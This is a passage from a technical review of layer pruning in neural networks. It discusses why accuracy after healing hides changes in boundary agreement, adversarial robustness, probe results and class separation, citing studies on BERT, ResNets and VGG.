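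Healing can also hide differences between ways of choosing which layers to remove. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compares its criterion with cosine similarity on eight tasks, using Llama-3-8B. With 25 per cent of the model removed, the two criteria gave similar results after healing. With 50 per cent removed, the new criterion did consistently better even after healing. Good performance after moderate pruning and retraining is therefore poor evidence that a criterion found the redundant layers.

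That comparison used each benchmark's training questions both to choose the layers and to heal the network. Some of the recovery may therefore come from practice on the task rather than from restoring general abilities. Gromov's use of web text avoids this problem.

Retraining repaired only about half of the damage from changing the layers in Garcia's experiments on Qwen3-8B. Without retraining, the changes tended to harm performance on exact answers (Garcia) and mathematical word problems (Sun and colleagues) more than on common-sense questions. Neither set of experiments shows whether retraining restores exact answers and multi-step reasoning as well as it restores multiple-choice accuracy.

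## Whether robustness and internal meaning survive when accuracy does

Language models can keep their benchmark accuracy after losing layers even though their predictions get worse. An image classifier's accuracy can also stay the same when its predictions change. Suppose a network and a changed version of it each classify 90 of 100 images correctly. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 20 images.

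Two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement can't exceed the sum of their error rates. It also can't be smaller than the difference between their accuracies. For example, in the tests by Liu, Sun and colleagues, the original ResNet-50 was 76.12 per cent accurate and the pruned 13-block version was 75.44 per cent accurate, so the two could disagree on anything from 0.68 to 48.44 per cent of the images.

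A stricter measure than accuracy is agreement, the share of inputs that the original and modified networks put in the same class. If they agree on 95 per cent of images, their accuracies differ by at most five points, but networks with equal accuracy may agree on fewer images. Agreement measures only whether behaviour stayed the same, so correcting a mistake lowers it as much as making a new one. Even high agreement can be misleading if most of the test images are easy.

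### Agreement near the decision boundary

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, therefore measure agreement on the inputs most likely to change class. A classifier's decision boundary consists of the inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can switch the predicted class. They define the disagreement between a divided network and the original as

Dis = Pr[the predicted classes differ | the input lies within a distance τ of the original's boundary]

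They divide a classifier into one component per class. Each component scores its own class, and the system picks the class with the highest score. If S is the set of units (such as neurons) in the original network and Sᵢ the set that component i uses, a valid division has to meet three conditions:

- Dis ≤ ε
- |Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ| / |Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ| ≤ γ for every pair of components
- |Sᵢ| / |S| ≤ 1 − η for every component

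Without the second and third conditions, ten copies of the whole network would count as a perfect division into ten parts. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues allow 10 per cent disagreement and an overlap of 0.5, and require every component to lose at least 30 per cent of the units.

Nobody can compute an input's distance to the boundary directly, so the logit margin, which is the highest logit minus the second highest, serves as an approximation. Disagreement is measured on the 20 per cent of inputs with the smallest margins. These inputs are not always the closest to the boundary, because the distance also depends on how fast the margin changes. For example, an input with a margin of 2 that falls by 10 per unit of distance is about 0.2 from the boundary, while an input with a margin of 1 that falls by 1 per unit is about 1 away.

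To build the components, the method also creates inputs close to the boundary. An adversarial attack alters an input until its predicted class changes. The method then repeatedly tests the midpoint between two inputs in different classes and keeps the half that still crosses the boundary. Ten steps reduce the distance between the two inputs about a thousandfold. Finally, the method learns which neurons or feature maps each component should keep, without changing any weights.

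The table shows results for BERT-small, a language transformer that sorts texts into 14 categories (DBPedia-14) or 4 (AG News). Wanda and mutual information are existing pruning criteria, included for comparison.

| Dataset | What the method removes | Disagreement (%) | Largest overlap | Valid division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia-14 | Neurons, by learned masks | 5.2 | 0.36 | Yes |
| AG News | Neurons, by learned masks | 21.3 | 0.40 | No |
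| DBPedia-14 | Single weights, by Wanda | 1.0 | 0.99 | No |
| DBPedia-14 | Neurons, by Wanda | 38.0 | 0.99 | No |
| DBPedia-14 | Neurons, by mutual information | 34.9 | 0.87 | No |

Two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-34 and an image transformer called DeiT-small, failed the test. Removing whole units made their components distinct enough, but the predictions near the boundary changed too often. Removing single weights could preserve the predictions, but only when the components were almost identical. Lee and colleagues report these image results only as passes or failures, without percentages.

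They conclude that language transformers "largely preserve semantic boundaries" and that image models often don't. The evidence for this contrast is thin. The only success came from one small language model on one of two datasets. The failure on the other dataset, AG News, shows that the task matters. The image models had a different task, so their architecture may not be the reason they failed.

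The AG News result also shows that summary figures can hide disagreement. The table of predicted against correct classes gives the share of inputs in each combination. Each changed prediction moves an input from one cell to another, so changing 21.25 per cent of the predictions could alter the cells by up to 42.5 points in total. The measured total was 17 points because most of the changes cancelled out.

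A system can agree well with the original model overall even when one of its components agrees poorly. On DBPedia-14, the worst component disagreed with the original on 50.7 per cent of its low-margin inputs. The system still worked because the other components' scores compensated, but an engineer couldn't safely reuse that component in another system.

These class modules each run through all the layers, so the results apply to groups of layers only by analogy. The fidelity condition would still be easy to apply to groups of layers. After deleting blocks from a ResNet-110, an experimenter could measure how often the predicted class changes among the fifth of images with the smallest original margins. If deletion changed 20 per cent of those predictions and no others, overall agreement would still be 96 per cent.

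### Accuracy under attack

A modified network can make the same predictions as the original on all ordinary images and still be less robust. In the toy network where layer B adds 1, deleting B didn't alter the prediction, but it roughly halved the change an attacker needed to flip it.

*Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. It used FGSM, PGD and C&W to attack 1,000 images that all 14 had classified correctly. The table gives top-5 accuracy, which is how often the right class is among the five that the model rates most likely, and the average share of attacks that succeeded.

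| Network | Top-5 accuracy (%) | Successful attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 93.45 | 73.33 |
| Inception V4 | 95.3 | 48.57 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 95.3 | 40.23 |
| MobileNet V2 | 90.29 | 97.63 |
| MobileNet V3 (small) | 87.40 | 92.27 |
| MobileNet V3 (large) | 91.34 | 91.10 |

Inception V4 and Inception-ResNet V2 are equally accurate, but attacks succeed about eight points more often on Inception V4. The small MobileNet V3 is less accurate than MobileNet V2 but more robust. In VGG networks, batch normalisation raised accuracy by more than a point at every depth, but it also raised the success rate of FGSM attacks by 3.93 points, C&W attacks by 1.80 and PGD attacks by 0.63.

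Deeper VGG networks were also more robust than shallower ones, but each network was trained separately, so the comparison doesn't show whether deleting layers from a trained network reduces robustness. Removing learned weights from a design can also improve robustness. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023) examines small networks that differ in a single operation. In the design with the highest ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, replacing one 3×3 convolution with average pooling, which has no weights to learn, improved adversarial robustness.

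A change to a trained network can remove its robustness and leave its accuracy almost intact. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, is a common way to make it robust. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that retraining only the first two groups of layers of such a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images destroyed its robustness but hardly changed its accuracy on ordinary images. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, later layers mattered more. This experiment retrained layers instead of deleting them, but it shows that an engineer who checks only accuracy could miss a loss of robustness.

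Retraining can also restore robustness after pruning. In *Beyond Pruning Criteria*, Bai, Tabia and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the feature maps from networks including ResNet-50 and VGG-16, choosing the maps by several methods, including at random. After fine-tuning, the networks recovered similar accuracy and robustness whichever method was used, and fine-tuning on adversarial images helped robustness most. If the same holds for whole layers, good robustness after fine-tuning wouldn't show that an engineer had chosen the right layers to delete.

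Bai and colleagues also propose a measure of how much each layer matters to robustness. They change a layer's weights, within a fixed limit, in the direction that most increases the loss on attacked images, and record the increase. Comparing the increases for layers in the same semantic module would show whether those layers matter equally to robustness, but not whether they can be deleted safely, because deletion is a much larger change.

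*DeepArc* claims that changes inside modules preserve robustness, but a network without adversarial training may have almost no robustness to preserve. Even the networks that Zhou and colleagues retrained on adversarial images classified almost no new PGD images correctly, so deleting layers could not have reduced their robustness much. A better test would use an adversarially trained network, or measure the smallest change to each image that flips its classification. The attacks would also have to target the changed network, since images designed to fool the original might not fool the new version.

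### Modules in adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks also have layers that are more alike than those of ordinarily trained networks. Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, found this in residual networks, even for distant layers, using CKA and two other measures. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) also reports greater similarity between layers, whether or not the networks learned from labels.

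With a fixed similarity threshold, *DeepArc* would probably find larger modules in such networks. For example, suppose that every pair of layers in a module must have a similarity of at least 0.9, and that similarity is multiplied by a constant factor for each layer of distance. A factor of 0.97 allows modules of four layers, while 0.99 allows 11. But the module boundaries might be less meaningful. The heatmaps of the robust networks lacked the clear squares of ordinary ones, and if similarity declines gradually, there is no sharp drop at which to place a boundary.

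Larger modules wouldn't necessarily be safer to change. Nguyen and colleagues associated long runs of similar layers with networks that are large for their training data, but adversarial training leaves less spare capacity. The narrowest network that Cianfarani and colleagues trained classified 99.68 per cent of its training images correctly after ordinary training, but only 50.90 per cent of the attacked training images after adversarial training. A network ten times as wide classified 98.90 per cent of the attacked images correctly. So similar layers in a robust network may not mean that it has more layers than it needs.

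CKA may also miss differences in robustness, because it measures how a layer arranges a whole set of images, whereas robustness depends on how the layer responds to small changes in one image. Two layers could therefore arrange the images alike but respond differently to an attack. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) uses frame CKA, a variant that is more sensitive to small-scale structure. By that measure, adversarial training made representations vary more from layer to layer.

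*Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* reports that robust networks' representations of attacked images closely resemble those of the original images. Modules that the scan finds in a robust network using ordinary images may therefore still describe that network under attack. Deleting blocks inside and outside those modules, without retraining, would show whether the modules also help to preserve robustness.

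### What a linear probe can detect

A change might preserve predictions and robustness but alter what the layers represent. Researchers often look for such changes by training linear classifiers, called linear probes, on a layer's output. If a probe on block 20 can tell cats from dogs in 95 per cent of new images, a flat boundary can separate most of the block's outputs for cats from those for dogs.

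Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the network can use it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, include a theorem that linear transformations don't affect separability, which holds as long as the transformation loses no information. So if deleting a VGG layer only changed the order of the features, a newly trained probe would still work even though the network's later layers would fail.

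According to the same work, new hidden weights in a network with one hidden layer improve accuracy if and only if they make the classes more separable, provided the output layer is always the best possible one for those weights. A deletion breaks this condition because the remaining layers were trained for the old representation.

An experimenter can make the test stricter by training a probe on the original network and applying it unchanged after the deletion. If the old probe still works, the information is in the same form as before. If only a probe trained after the deletion works, the information has survived, but the later layers may not be able to use it.

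Probes also detect only the properties for which they have labels. A probe for animal species doesn't test whether a layer still represents pose or background. A probe can also succeed by memorising its training images. If a layer has 1,000 values per image, a linear classifier can sort almost any 1,001 images into two groups, even if the labels are random. A probe's accuracy is therefore meaningful only on images it wasn't trained on.

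### The law of data separation

Probe accuracy also has a ceiling. Once a probe classifies every image correctly, it can't register any further improvement. He and Su (2023), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, use a measure that continues to change after that point:

D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺)

SS_w describes how widely the images of each class scatter around their class average, and SS_b describes how widely the class averages scatter around the overall average. The symbol ⁺ denotes a generalised inverse, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. D is the spread within classes relative to the spread between them, so a lower value means better separation. If a layer has a single output and two equally common classes have averages of −1 and +1, D equals the variance within each class.

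He and Su found that D falls by roughly the same factor at every layer:

D_l ≈ ρˡ D₀

D₀ is the value for the raw images, D_l is the value after l layers, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. In a 20-layer fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, ρ was 0.818, so each layer removed about 18 per cent of the remaining D, and D halved every 3.45 layers. At that rate, D would be 2.2 per cent of its original value after 19 layers. In nine networks with 4, 8 or 20 layers, the correlation between log D and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1.

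The pattern also appeared in AlexNet and VGG-13. In residual networks, it held from one building block to the next but not from one layer to the next within a block. It was less clear in ResNet-18 than in shallower residual networks, and He and Su did not find it in BERT.

The evidence has other limits. He and Su calculated D from the training images, usually only 1,000 of them, which they shrank to 10×10 pixels. For each training method, they tried five or seven learning rates and kept the network that fitted the law best. The pattern appeared only with batch normalisation and after long training. Separating the training images well also doesn't guarantee good predictions. In one comparison, the network that followed the law classified only 23.85 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 19.67 per cent for a network that didn't.

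He and Su also argue that equal progress makes a network's separation less sensitive to changes in its weights. For example, if two layers each multiply D by 0.5, adding 0.01 to both factors raises their product from 0.25 to 0.2601. If one layer multiplies D by 0.25 and the other by 1, the product rises from 0.25 to 0.2626. The argument assumes that a disturbance affects every layer's factor equally, which He and Su consider improbable in practice. It also concerns changes to the weights, so it doesn't show that the network resists altered images.

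### How a layer can contribute and still be dispensable

The law seems to contradict the idea that the later layers of a semantic module add little, because under the law every layer reduces D by 18 per cent. In support of that idea, Kornblith and colleagues saw probe accuracy level off in a very deep network, and Lu and colleagues saw the same with graph modularity.

Accuracy can look unchanged even when D rises, because the two measure different things. In the case with a single output, if D starts at 1 and each class follows a bell curve, the best threshold misclassifies about 16 per cent of the images. After 19 layers with ρ = 0.818, it misclassifies fewer than one in ten billion. If five of those layers are missing and each of the others still reduces D by the same factor, the final D is 2.7 times as large, but the error rate is still only about two in 100,000. On 10,000 test images,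 accuracy would almost certainly look unchanged.

High CKA between two layers doesn't rule out a contribution from the second either. Suppose both layers represent background colour in a direction unrelated to class, with a variance of 100. In another direction, two classes have means of −1 and +1, and the variance within each class falls from 0.5 in the first layer to 0.409 in the second. D falls by 18 per cent, but CKA between the layers is above 0.999 because background colour accounts for nearly all the variance in both. The large shared component that Nguyen and colleagues found in long runs of similar layers could hide progress in the same way.

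The studies also differ in their networks and images. He and Su's clearest results come from training images and networks of at most 20 layers. Lu's graphs use test images, and semantic modules are most prominent in networks with more than 100 layers. An experimenter could compute D for every block of a ResNet-110, on both training and test images, and check whether D still decreases inside the modules.

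Even if a 20-layer network follows the law closely and every layer contributes equally, not all the layers are necessary for the task, because a shorter network trained from the start could do better. He and Su's 8-layer networks separated the Fashion-MNIST classes better by the final layer than their 20-layer networks did. The best depths were 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10.

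The law implies that removing a layer from the 20-layer network would raise the final D by 22 per cent, wherever the layer was, if the remaining layers kept reducing D by the same factor. Experiments could test this. If the layers form semantic modules, removing one inside a long module should do less harm than removing one outside it. Layers that reduce D equally wouldn't necessarily be interchangeable, though, because they could do so by performing different operations.

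### Whether the same features survive

An unchanged output would be better evidence about internal meaning if similar predictions required similar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) calls this link "far from obvious". It proves an upper limit on how much two models' representations can differ, given how close their predicted probabilities are by a particular measure. But the limit is loose, and extending the analysis to earlier layers would first require solving an open problem. Matching probabilities are therefore weak evidence of what the remaining middle layers represent after blocks are removed from the middle of a network.

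Similar representations don't guarantee similar predictions either, although *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) describes different predictions as less likely when the representations just before the output are similar. The paper also repeats an earlier comparison of robust networks using three measures besides linear CKA, because the choice of measure can substantially affect the result.

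A more direct test would check whether particular features survive the change. For example, an experimenter could identify a direction in a late block's representation that corresponds to wheels, delete an earlier block, and check whether pictures of trucks still activate that direction. The experimenter could then remove the direction from the representation in both the original and the changed network to see whether each relies on it to recognise trucks. If the changed network recognises trucks just as well as the original but no longer relies on the direction, it has kept its accuracy by using other features.
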